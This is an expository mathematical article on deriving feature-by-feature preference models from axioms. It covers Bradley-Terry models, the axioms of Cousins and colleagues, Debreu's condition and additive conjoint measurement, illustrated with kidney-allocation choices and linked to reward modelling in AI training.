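# Deriving feature-by-feature preference models from axioms, and what this gives to learning from human comparisons

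## What does it mean for a preference model to break down by feature?

A preference model is a mathematical rule that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Psychologists have used such models since the 1920s, statisticians use them to rank sports teams, and AI developers now fit them to human judgments to train language models. The data come from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. This format is popular because people find it far easier to pick the better of two options than to score either one consistently, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

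A preference model breaks down by feature if it scores each described attribute of an option separately and then adds up the scores, as any points system does. This form seems so natural that modellers often use it without asking whether people's choices fit it. Researchers have studied what must be true of someone's choices for the form to be right, beginning with the measurement theory of the 1960s and recently in work on AI alignment.

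### Two patients, one kidney

Suppose that a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could receive it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about choices of this kind. One of their sample questions sets a patient with 3 dependents and 1 year on the waiting list against a patient with no dependents and 7 years on the list. With an invented estimate of the years of life that each would gain from the transplant, the question looks like this:

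| | Dependents | Life-years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Patient B | 0 | 15 | 7 |

The columns are features. Each row is a profile, which is an option written as a list of feature values. Patient A's profile is (3, 10, 1).

Many people do not always answer a hard question like this the same way, as Kyle Boerstler and colleagues found in 2024 when they repeated some kidney questions over ten days. A preference model therefore usually predicts a choice probability, H(x, y), which is the probability that a person shown x and y chooses x.

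To get there, most models first give each option a score, h(x), which is a single number. Four of the 20 interviewees did something similar when the choice was hard and handed out points to each patient. Here is one possible scheme, with made-up numbers but with rules of a kind that interviewees described:

- dependents: 1.5 if the patient has any, 0 if none
- life-years gained: 0.1 for each year
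- years waiting: 0.6 if more than 6, otherwise 0

The cut-off for waiting is less arbitrary than it looks. The interviewers had told participants that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants then counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Under the scheme the two patients come out as

h(A) = 1.5 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.5

h(B) = 0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1

A link function, σ, turns the gap of 0.4 into a probability. (Statisticians, strictly speaking, reserve the name for the inverse of σ.) The most common choice is the logistic function,

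σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

an S-shaped curve on which a gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. For the two patients,

H(A, B) = σ(2.5 − 2.1) = σ(0.4) = 1 / (1 + 0.670) ≈ 0.60.

This person gives the kidney to patient A about six times in ten.

A model that applies the logistic function to a difference of scores is called a Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They gave each competitor i a positive strength u(i) and set the probability that i beats j at u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)). The score is the logarithm of the strength. Patient A's strength is therefore e^2.5, or about 12.2, and patient B's is about 8.2, so the probability is 12.2 / (12.2 + 8.2), which is again 0.60.

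*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this curve from an assumption about how judges err. Each judge perceives the true score of each option plus some personal bias, and picks whichever option looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a bell curve, this gives the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927. A standard bell curve would turn the gap of 0.4 into a probability of 0.66, though rescaling the scores makes the two curves almost the same.

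The scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both patients' scores leaves every prediction the same, since the formula uses only the gap between them. For AI training, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a learned score by how well it predicts new comparisons, and warns against reading the raw number as an absolute utility.

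### Four nested forms

The scheme above is one instance of a fairly restrictive kind of model. In the table, d is the number of features, x₁ is the value of the first feature of x, x₂ is the value of the second, and so on.

| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any rule | H(x, y), with no further condition |
| Difference of scores | H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)), with σ increasing and σ(0) = ½ |
| Additive score | the same, with h(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d) |
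| Linear score | the same, with h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d |

Every linear score is additive, every additive score gives a difference of scores, and every difference of scores is a rule. The converse of each statement is false, and people in the kidney interviews illustrate each case.

A sensible rule can lead to choices that no score can reproduce. One interviewee called life-years the "number one priority" and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". If "close" means within 4 years, this rule can produce a cycle among three patients who have waited equally long. Patient C would gain 10 years and has 2 dependents, D would gain 13 and has 1, and E would gain 16 and has none. C and D are close on life-years, so C wins on dependents, and D beats E for the same reason. But C and E are 6 years apart, so E beats C. A score h would have to satisfy h(C) > h(D) > h(E) > h(C),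 which is impossible, so the rule falls outside the second form.

Other people's scores do not split into separate parts. Another interviewee reasoned that ten extra years would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". This could be turned into a rule under which dependents earn 1.5 points only when the transplant brings at least ten years. Each patient still gets a single number, and no cycles arise, but having dependents adds 1.5 points for a patient who gains ten years and nothing for one who gains five. In an additive score, going from no dependents to three adds h₁(3) − h₁(0) whatever the other features are. Life-years gained is therefore what modellers call a context feature, meaning that its value changes how another feature counts.

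The difference between additive and linear scores is the one that matters most for the kidney work. Three of the interviewees treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter. One of them explained that in the case of one child losing a parent and in the case of two, the suffering is "enormous in both situations". An additive score has no trouble with this, because the function for each feature can have any shape:

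h₁(0) = 0, h₁(1) = h₁(2) = h₁(3) = 1.5

When two patients differ only in dependents, the person picks a patient with one dependent over a patient with none with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82. If one patient has two dependents and the other has one, the person picks either with probability σ(0), or 0.50. A linear score gives each dependent the same weight w, so the gap is w in both comparisons and the model must predict the same probability for both. No value of w gives both 0.82 and 0.50. A linear Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the two comparisons would predict the average, 0.66, which is wrong for each. Its error would be larger for three dependents against one, a comparison it had not seen, where it would predict 0.79 although the person's probability is still 0.50.

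A modeller who knew about the threshold could keep the linear score by replacing the count of dependents with a yes-or-no feature. But the modeller would have to know the threshold beforehand, and people have different thresholds or none. Half of the 20 interviewees applied a threshold or some other non-linear transformation to at least one feature. The modeller also can't get exact weights by asking people. Many participants said that weighing features and adding up the weights was the strategy closest to their own, but in the follow-up discussion they could give only relative weights. The modeller therefore has to infer the shape of each function from people's choices.

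### Axioms and characterisations

In this field, an axiom is a condition on the choice probabilities themselves and doesn't mention scores. The simplest is complementarity, H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x). If a person chooses A with probability 0.60 when A appears first, they should choose B with probability 0.40 when B appears first. An experimenter can check this by swapping the two patients on the screen, but can't check scores this way because they are not observable.

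A characterisation is a theorem that connects the two levels by showing that a model has a certain form exactly when the stated axioms hold. If the axioms hold, the modeller can use the form without further justification. The form also requires the axioms, so a single clear violation of any of them is enough to rule it out.

Pukdee and colleagues prove, for example, that comparison data fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if the odds of one option being preferred to another are always a ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to each option. For patients A and B, the odds are 12.2 to 8.2, or about 1.5 to 1. The odds therefore multiply along a chain. Under this model, someone who prefers A to B at 1.5 to 1, and B to a third patient at 2 to 1, must prefer A to the third patient at 3 to 1, or 75 percent of the time. One can test this prediction by asking three questions enough times,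 without estimating any score.

Most modellers have avoided this trouble by picking a convenient class of models and seeing how well it predicts. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that studies of dilemmas for self-driving cars and of the allocation of scarce resources fitted linear scores to people's comparisons without testing whether the people reasoned linearly. Neural networks, by contrast, can learn the threshold on dependents, but they spread it over thousands of parameters, where the person who holds the rule could not recognise it.

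Deriving a preference model from axioms shows each of its assumptions separately. An additive score, for example, assumes that dependents are worth the same at every level of life-years gained, and a modeller who writes one down may not notice this. If the assumption is stated as an axiom, the modeller can explain it to the interviewee who worried about leaving a child behind, and she can reject it. The modeller then knows which part of the structure to give up for her and which parts can stay. The derivation doesn't make the axioms true of anybody, and a class of models derived from a false axiom is as wrong as one picked for convenience.

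A survey by Keswani and colleagues suggests that people want models to mirror a person's reasoning in settings like kidney allocation, but that this demand is fairly weak elsewhere. This partly answers the objection that a linear model's inner workings don't matter if it predicts a person's choices well enough. The researchers asked 150 people in the United States to compare three AIs and to assume that all three were equally accurate. One explained itself and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would, one gave an accurate but alien explanation, and one gave no explanation. A statistically clear majority preferred the human-like reasoner in 5 of 16 domains, including medical allocation, bail and moral dilemmas. For weather forecasts, many people had no preference. The survey was small and hypothetical, and equal accuracy is a generous assumption.

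### Comparisons in the training of AI systems

The largest current use of pairwise comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the default objective for training the reward model. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score. For the two kidney patients, the loss is 0.51 if the person chose A, the likelier choice, and 0.91 if the person chose B. Training adjusts r until the average loss is small.

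Sun and colleagues explain why the score here has to be a function of the option's description. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots from people's votes can estimate a separate score for each chatbot because it has many comparisons of each. One such leaderboard covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. But an individual answer to an individual prompt typically appears in only one comparison. The only way to score it, or to score an answer that nobody has compared yet, is to predict the score from what the answer is like. In 1973 the statistician Springall did this with a linear score on listed characteristics. Reward models use a neural network on an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that encodes the text and whose entries have no individual meaning.

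Of the four forms, the usual reward model is a difference of scores and nothing more specific. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions as that preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the gap between two numbers matters, and annotators do not differ systematically, and adds that real data often violate these. None of these assumptions concerns features. A network could happen to learn an additive score, but neither its design nor its training objective requires one.

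### A class of models derived from axioms

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, look for a model between the linear score and the opaque network. They want it to capture the thresholds and points systems that people described in the kidney interviews, which several of them had also worked on. They state five axioms. Three concern choice probabilities in general and are meant to yield a difference of scores. The other two concern features and are meant to yield a sum, or a sum whose terms may shift with a few context features. The resulting models first apply an editing rule to each feature, such as "any dependents or none", and then add up the edited values. The computer learns these rules from the person's own choices. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in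 2026, with tests on real and simulated kidney decisions. By "cognitively faithful" they mean that the model's steps should match the steps in the person's head, so that the person can inspect the model and object to it. They also say that their axioms describe an ideal, which is how someone would prefer to decide without constraints, and they leave open whether a model built on them copies how people actually choose or a tidier version of it.

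## Which axioms make choices depend on a difference of scores?

Cousins and colleagues derive a difference of scores, H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)), from the three of their axioms that leave features aside:

- Complementarity: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x).
- Weak transitivity: there is a continuous function f such that H(x, z) = f(H(x, y), H(y, z)) for all options x, y and z.
- Codomain span: for every option x and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option y with H(x, y) = p.

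Complementarity implies that H(x, x) = ½, because comparing an option with itself gives H(x, x) = 1 − H(x, x).

Under weak transitivity, knowing how often a person picks x over y and y over z is enough to compute how often they pick x over z. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) calls the middle option a "bridge" and points out that in a Bradley-Terry model, the result for how often x is picked over z is the same whichever bridge one uses.

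A simple decision rule can break the axiom. To test their models, Cousins and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who gives one point to the patient who would gain more life-years, one to each patient with dependents and one to each patient who has waited more than six years. They added random noise from a standard bell curve to the difference in points, so a lead of one point wins 84 percent of the time and a lead of two points wins 98 percent. For example, three patients might have waited equally long, all have dependents, and stand to gain 12, 11 and 10 life-years. Every comparison among them has a lead of one point, so f(0.84, 0.84) must be 0.84. If the last patient is replaced by one who would gain 11 years and has no dependents, the first still leads the second by one point and the second leads the new patient by one, but the first leads the new patient by two. This requires f(0.84,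 0.84) to be 0.98, so no function f can fit both cases. The axiom fails because the point for life-years depends on which two patients are compared, and so can't be part of any one patient's score.

Cousins and colleagues call codomain span a technical condition. No finite list of options satisfies it, so one has to imagine the list of patients extended without limit. For example, one of their two kidney datasets describes patients by four features with three possible values each. That makes 81 profiles, so comparisons with any given patient can produce at most 81 different probabilities. The axiom also implies that there is no best patient, because for every patient there must be another whom the person would choose instead 99% of the time.

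### Complementarity alone excludes nothing

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 3.4, has four items, and item 1 uses only complementarity. If the options are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then there are a score h and a function h_out such that H(x, y) = h_out(h(x) − h(y)).

This resembles a difference of scores, but h_out doesn't have to be increasing, and without that the formula fits anything. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of choices that go in a circle. Give rock the score 1, paper 2 and scissors 4:

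| Comparison | Gap in scores | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Paper against rock | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Scissors against paper | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Rock against scissors | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |

Setting h_out(1) = h_out(2) = h_out(−3) = 1 reproduces the game, and complementarity gives the reverse comparisons. Since h_out(3) must then be 0, the function goes up and down as the gap grows. Each pair has its own gap, so h_out is just a look-up table of the person's choices.

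The proof extends this trick to any countable set by using powers of two as scores, because the gap between two different powers of two identifies the pair. The larger score is the next power of two strictly above the gap, and subtracting the gap from it gives the smaller score. The paper instead rounds the gap up to the nearest power of two, which fails for neighbours such as 1 and 2. Complementarity is needed here only to give H(x, x) the same value for every option, since all those comparisons share the gap 0. The same trick would fit the interviewee whose rule led from patient C to D to E and back to C. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in item 1 aren't unique and that the choices may be intransitive. Item 1 therefore doesn't support any particular model of choice.

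### From three axioms to a single score

Item 2 uses all three axioms. It states that H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)) for some score h and function σ, where σ is now continuous and increasing, stays strictly between 0 and 1, and satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The shortest derivation uses the way f combines probabilities.

Take any three probabilities p, q and r strictly between 0 and 1. By codomain span there are options x, y, z and w with H(x, y) = p, H(y, z) = q and H(z, w) = r. One can compute H(x, w) by going through z or by going through y, and the two answers must agree:

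f(f(p, q), r) = f(p, f(q, r))

Mathematicians call such a function associative. Addition is also associative, and f resembles it in two other ways. Setting z = y gives f(p, ½) = p, so ½ behaves like zero. Setting z = x gives f(p, 1 − p) = ½, so 1 − p behaves like minus p.

It follows that f increases in each argument. Combining with 1 − q undoes combining with q, so for a fixed q, different values of p give different results. A continuous function on an interval that never repeats a value must be either increasing or decreasing. At q = ½ the function is increasing, because f(p, ½) = p, and the direction can't flip as q changes gradually. Since f is increasing, f(p, q) is never 1 when p and q are both below 1, because a slightly larger p would give a result above 1. Similarly, it is never 0 when both are above 0.

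The probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 therefore form what mathematicians call a continuous group under f. Every continuous group on an open interval is ordinary addition in disguise. One can see this by building a ruler:

1. Choose a unit, say 0.6, and mark it 1. Mark f(0.6, 0.6) as 2, the result of combining three copies as 3, and so on.
2. The marks eventually pass every probability below 1. If they piled up at some limit L below 1, then f(L, 0.6) would equal L, but only ½ leaves L unchanged.
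3. By continuity there is a probability r between 0.5 and 0.6 with f(r, r) = 0.6. Mark it ½. Halve again to get ¼, and so on.
4. Fill in the remaining marks by continuity, and give 1 − p the negative of the mark of p.

If f comes from a Bradley-Terry model, the marks ½, 1, 2 and 3 fall at the probabilities 0.551, 0.600, 0.692 and 0.771. Let σ be the function that takes a mark to its probability. Combining probabilities then means adding marks:

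H(x, z) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) + σ⁻¹(H(y, z)))

Probabilities of 0 and 1 have no mark, so we must rule out certain choices before turning marks into scores. Suppose that a person always picked A over Z. By codomain span, there are options B and C such that the choice between any two of A, B and C is uncertain but not an exact tie. If the choice between B and Z were uncertain, then the choice between A and Z would combine two uncertain choices and would be uncertain too. The choice between B and Z must therefore be certain, and so must the choice between C and Z by the same argument. Each of A, B and C then either always beats Z or always loses to it, so at least two of them have the same probability of beating Z. When f is applied to their choices against Z, it gives these two the same probability against each other as either has against itself, which is ½. This contradicts the absence of ties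 among A, B and C, so no choice is certain.

The scores now take one line. Choose any option x₀ as a reference and define h(x) = σ⁻¹(H(x, x₀)). Then

H(x, y) = f(H(x, x₀), H(x₀, y)) = σ(h(x) − h(y)).

If σ is logistic and patient B from the kidney example is the reference, B's score is 0 and patient A's is σ⁻¹(0.60), or about 0.4. These are the earlier scores, 2.1 for B and 2.5 for A, minus 2.1. Once the reference and unit are chosen, the person's choice probabilities determine every score.

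The statement of weak transitivity needs a correction. Cousins and colleagues require f to be continuous on the whole square of probabilities from 0 to 1, including the edges. No rule can meet this requirement together with the other two axioms, so the axioms as written exclude every model, including Bradley-Terry. The conflict arises at the corner where the first probability is 1 and the second is 0. Since f(p, 1 − p) is always ½, continuity would make f equal to ½ there. But for any fixed q above 0, f(p, q) approaches 1 as p approaches 1, so continuity would also make f equal to 1 there. In a Bradley-Terry model, for example, 0.999 and 0.001 combine to 0.5, while 0.999999 and 0.001 combine to 0.999. Requiring continuity only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 removes the conflict, and the derivation above uses nothing more. With that change the converse also holds, provided that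 the scores cover all real numbers, so item 2 becomes a true characterisation.

### A gap in the published proof

Cousins and colleagues derive item 2 differently. They first show that f is symmetric, f(p, q) = f(q, p), by cutting both probabilities into many small equal steps whose order can't matter. They then cite a theorem from *Deep Sets* (2017), a paper by Manzil Zaheer and colleagues on neural networks that take a set as input. They conclude that f(p, q) = ρ(φ(p) + φ(q)) for some continuous functions ρ and φ, each of which maps a single number to a single number.

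*On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) states the continuous version of the theorem, in which a function of up to p elements that ignores their order has the form ρ(φ + … + φ) and φ takes values in p dimensions. For a function of two probabilities, φ therefore returns a pair of numbers. The rest of the proof treats φ as an invertible function that returns a single number, which it needs to get one score per option, but the theorem doesn't provide such a φ.

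Symmetry and continuity don't guarantee that a function of two probabilities can be written as ρ(φ(p) + φ(q)), where φ is continuous and returns a single number. The function max(p, q), which returns the larger probability, is symmetric, continuous and even associative, but it can't be written this way. Suppose it could. Setting p = q gives ρ(2φ(p)) = p, so φ never repeats a value and, because it is continuous, must always rise or always fall. Then some m between 0.5 and 0.9 satisfies φ(m) + φ(m) = φ(0.5) + φ(0.9). Applying ρ gives m on the left and 0.9 on the right, a contradiction. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) has a general theorem on limits of this sort.

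One can always recover p from f(p, q) and q, but not always from max(p, q) and q. If the larger of two numbers is 0.9 and one of them is 0.9, the other could be any number up to 0.9. János Aczél used this property of f in the late 1940s to prove the result that item 2 needs. If a continuous associative function on an interval always gives different results for different values of one argument while the other is held fixed, it has the form φ⁻¹(φ(p) + φ(q)) for a continuous, strictly monotonic φ. *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* (2011), which extends the theorem to more than two arguments, notes that symmetry need not be assumed in Aczél's two-argument case. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) likewise lists symmetry as a consequence. So item 2 is correct once one repairs the continuity condition, but its proof needs Aczél's theorem in place of the one from *Deep Sets*, and it then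 no longer needs a separate argument for symmetry.

### The shape of σ stays open

The three axioms fix the form σ(h(x) − h(y)) but leave σ itself free. Suppose that a person picks A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.6. If σ is logistic, the odds multiply: 7/3 times 3/2 is 3.5, so the person picks A over C with probability 3.5/4.5, or 0.778. If σ is the standard bell-curve function, the marks for 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.524 and 0.253, their sum is 0.778, and the probability for that mark is 0.782. (That 0.778 appears in both calculations is a coincidence.)

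Both rules satisfy all three axioms, but telling them apart on this question would be impractical. Even with the other two probabilities known exactly, it would take about 46,000 answers to bring the standard error down to half the difference between the rules' predictions. The rules are easier to tell apart on lopsided choices. If the other two probabilities are both 0.9, the logistic function gives 0.988 for the third and the bell curve gives 0.995. An upset is then more than twice as likely under the logistic function, and about 1,000 answers would be enough by the same measure.

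In *Cardinal Consistency of Reciprocal Preference Relations*, Chiclana, Herrera-Viedma and colleagues (2009) had solved nearly the same equation for experts who state how strongly they prefer one alternative to another on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed that f is increasing, which codomain span makes unnecessary. They also show that plain addition can leave the probability scale. Under the rule H(x, z) = H(x, y) + H(y, z) − 0.5, the values 0.9 and 0.9 would combine to 1.3. All solutions of their equation are the same up to a relabelling of the scale, and they conclude from this that multiplying odds is the most appropriate rule. This is a reasonable convention for strengths of preference on an arbitrary scale. But a probability is an observable frequency, so relabelling it changes the predictions, and the argument can't settle whether a person's σ is logistic.

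An axiom about larger menus can settle it. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that adding further options to a menu should not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y. Cousins and colleagues show in their Theorem 3.7 that Luce's choice axiom makes σ logistic. When a person chooses one patient out of A, B and C, it is trivially true that

P(A)/P(C) = P(A)/P(B) × P(B)/P(C).

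By the choice axiom, each of these ratios equals the odds in the corresponding pairwise comparison, so the odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the marks on the ruler are log-odds and σ is the logistic function. In the example, the three probabilities must be in the ratio 7 : 3 : 2, which gives 0.583, 0.250 and 0.167 for the full menu and 7/9 for A against C. Someone with a bell-curve σ has odds of 3.58 for A against C rather than 3.5, so no probabilities for the menu of three can match all three pairwise comparisons. Such a person can still choose among three patients, for example by forming a noisy impression of each and taking the best, but this breaks Luce's axiom.

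A logistic σ doesn't require the full choice axiom. It is enough that odds multiply along a chain, a condition that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955. Luce and Patrick Suppes later stated an equivalent "product rule", under which a cycle of three results is equally likely in either direction. In the example, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate comparisons is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.222, or 0.093. The chance of the reverse cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, is 0.778 × 0.4 × 0.3, which is also 0.093. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of chatbot rankings, stresses that two-option comparisons can test only the product rule, because Luce's axiom concerns what happens when the set of options changes.

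The distinction matters because the choice axiom has a well-known weakness with similar options. Suppose a person picks patients A and B equally often to receive a kidney, and then a third patient joins who is almost a copy of A. If the person treats the two near-copies alike, Luce's axiom requires all three to have a probability of one third. But someone who first weighs A's kind of case against B's would still choose B half the time and each near-copy a quarter of the time, so the ratio of A to B would fall from 1 : 1 to 1 : 2. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. It does not affect the logistic σ for pairwise comparisons, where a modeller can adopt the product rule alone. Cousins and colleagues themselves remark that Theorem 3.7 is only as interesting as Luce's axiom is believable.

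### Debreu's condition on four options

Debreu had given his own derivation of a difference of scores in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, which Cousins and colleagues do not cite. He kept complementarity and replaced weak transitivity with a condition on any four options a, b, c and d:

if H(a, b) ≥ H(c, d), then H(a, c) ≥ H(b, d).

The condition is necessary because if h(a) − h(b) is at least h(c) − h(d), then rearranging shows that h(a) − h(c) is at least h(b) − h(d). Debreu proved that it is also sufficient if, for every probability between H(b, a) and H(c, a), there is an option d such that H(d, a) equals that probability. Then there is a score for which larger differences always go with larger choice probabilities, and it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

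At the time, most economists thought that choices reveal only how a person ranks options, not the distances between them. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), Suppes opposed this view in his work on stochastic choice, among other areas. On Debreu's account, if someone picks A over B 60 percent of the time and C over D 90 percent of the time, these choices reveal a larger gap between C and D than between A and B.

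Given codomain span, Debreu's axioms and the repaired axioms of Cousins and colleagues allow exactly the same rules. They differ when the range of options is limited. Debreu's requirement of no holes doesn't require every probability to be reachable from every option, so scores may stop at a best and a worst option. His condition on four options a, b, c and d also excludes rock-paper-scissors by itself. Let a and c both be paper, b rock and d scissors. Because paper does better against rock than against scissors, the condition would require paper's chance against paper, which is ½, to be at least as high as rock's chance against scissors. But rock's chance against scissors is higher than ½.

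Weak transitivity, by contrast, does not exclude rock-paper-scissors. If each winning move always wins, the axiom requires f(1, 1) = 0, f(0, 0) = 1 and f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = ½, and combining a probability with ½ must leave it unchanged. A continuous function can meet all these conditions. Codomain span, the supposedly technical axiom, is what excludes the game in item 2.

Debreu's condition would also be easier to test than weak transitivity. A researcher can refute it by finding four options whose choice probabilities are in the wrong order. Refuting weak transitivity requires two chains with the same pair of probabilities but different results, as with the point-counter above. Probabilities estimated from real answers seldom match exactly.

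### What the three axioms imply together

The strangest consequence is the ban on choices made with certainty. Suppose a person ranks three patients, A above B above C, and always follows the ranking. These choices violate weak transitivity even if codomain span is not assumed. With C as the bridge between A and B, the probability of choosing A over B must be f(1, 0). With C as the bridge from A back to A, f(1, 0) must be ½. But the person always picks A over B, so the probability is 1. Weak transitivity therefore allows a perfectly predictable cycle of three options but forbids a perfectly predictable ranking of them. Cousins and colleagues recognise that certainty and weak transitivity are incompatible, though they don't spell out this case.

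The other four simulated decision-makers in the kidney test follow fixed rules and choose at random only to break ties, so they, like the point-counter, don't satisfy the axioms. A fitted model can still approximate their rules, because a large enough gap in scores brings the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option arbitrarily close to 1. But the theorem doesn't justify the model's form for these decision-makers.

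The axioms also imply strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that a person picks x over y and y over z at least half the time each. Both gaps, h(x) − h(y) and h(y) − h(z), are then zero or more. The gap between x and z is their sum, so it is at least as large as either of them. Since σ is increasing, H(x, z) is at least as large as both H(x, y) and H(y, z). Chiclana and colleagues list this condition along with milder ones, and the example with 0.7 and 0.6 shows how much each demands:

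| Condition | Requirement on H(A, C) |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 |
| Difference of scores with logistic σ | exactly 0.778 |

Despite its name, weak transitivity combined with the other two axioms leads to a stronger requirement than any of the three stochastic conditions in the table.

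Cousins and colleagues call their axioms strictly weaker than those of classical choice theory. As an example, they say that weak transitivity doesn't assume transitive preferences or a single latent utility (an unobserved score behind all the choices). This is true of weak transitivity alone, as rock-paper-scissors shows. The axiom excludes nothing on a finite list in which no two chains share the same pair of probabilities. But they never use it alone. Item 2 of their theorem states that a single latent score exists when weak transitivity is combined with complementarity and codomain span, so the preferences derived from that score are transitive.

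The three axioms of Cousins and colleagues are weaker than Luce's in that they allow any σ of the right general shape, but they are no weaker on transitivity. The paper's introduction lists strong forms of transitivity among the classical assumptions that decades of experiments have contradicted, yet the axioms imply one of them, strong stochastic transitivity. If someone's choices violate it, no σ and h can reproduce them. Adding context features doesn't help, because the models that include them rest on the same three axioms.

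## When can a ranking be written as a sum over features?

The three axioms of Cousins and colleagues exclude anyone who always follows a ranking. An older theory, additive conjoint measurement, starts from exactly such a person. It uses no probabilities, only a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties. Write x ≽ y if x ranks at least as high as y, and x ∼ y if the two tie. The theory states when there are functions h₁, …, h_d such that

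x ≽ y exactly when h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d) ≥ h₁(y₁) + … + h_d(y_d).

This theory grew out of a dispute about whether psychologists can measure anything. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end and counting them, but preferences can't be combined this way. By the 1940s, as Luce and Suppes recall in *Representational Measurement Theory*, a number of physicists and philosophers of physics had decided that sound psychological measurement was impossible. Debreu in 1960 and, independently, Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964 got around the problem by using a step on one feature as the unit for measuring steps on another. David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky wrote the standard treatment in 1971, in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*.

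### Preferential independence

If a ranking can be written as a sum over features, a feature value that two options share adds the same amount to both sums, so it can't affect which option ranks higher. This property is called preferential independence. Formally, for any set J of features, if (x_J, z) ≽ (y_J, z) for one choice z of values for the other features, then the same preference holds for every z.

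One of the kidney interviewees, on the reading given earlier, counted dependents only when the transplant would bring at least ten years. Under that rule, two patients who differ only in dependents tie if both would gain five years, but not if both would gain fifteen, so independence fails. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They say independence is almost universally accepted in decision analysis, but warn that it is easy to find cases where it is wrong. Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from a poor choice of features. In the interviewee's case, a modeller could replace the two features with a single one, whether the children will be grown up when the parent dies. The ranking might then be written as a sum, but the modeller would have to know her reason beforehand.

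Independence has to hold for sets of features as well as for single ones. Suppose that dependents earn 1.5 points when the transplant brings at least ten years and 0.5 points when it brings fewer. As before, each life-year earns 0.1 and a wait of more than six years earns 0.6. Each feature satisfies independence on its own, because dependents, more life-years and a long wait always help. But suppose one patient has dependents and has just joined the list, while another has no dependents and has waited seven years. If both would gain five years, the second patient leads by 0.6 to 0.5. If both would gain fifteen, the first leads by 1.5 to 0.6. The trade-off between dependents and waiting therefore changes with life-years, so independence fails for that pair of features. If the modeller had recorded only dependents and life-years, they would have found no violation of independence.

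### Nine patients

With two features, independence is not enough for a sum. In this example a person ranks nine patients from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest):

| | b₁: 5 life-years | b₂: 10 life-years | b₃: 15 life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁: no dependents | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| a₂: one dependent | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| a₃: three dependents | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Suppose an additive score exists. Since (a₁, b₂) beats (a₂, b₁), going from 5 to 10 life-years must be worth more than going from no dependents to one. Since (a₂, b₃) beats (a₃, b₂), going from 10 to 15 life-years must be worth more than going from one dependent to three. Together, these imply that going from 5 to 15 life-years is worth more than going from no dependents to three, so (a₁, b₃) should beat (a₃, b₁). But the person ranks (a₃, b₁) higher, at 6 against 5, so no sum reproduces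 the ranking.

The condition that this person violates is double cancellation:

if (a₁, b₂) ≽ (a₂, b₁) and (a₂, b₃) ≽ (a₃, b₂), then (a₁, b₃) ≽ (a₃, b₁).

Double cancellation gets its name from the proof that a sum requires it. If we add the two inequalities, the terms for a₂ and b₂ appear on both sides and cancel. The Thomsen condition is the same statement with ties (∼) in place of ≽. The table has no ties, so the Thomsen condition can't fail there. Bouyssou and Pirlot use a similar ranking of nine options to show that independence and the Thomsen condition together don't guarantee a sum on a short list.

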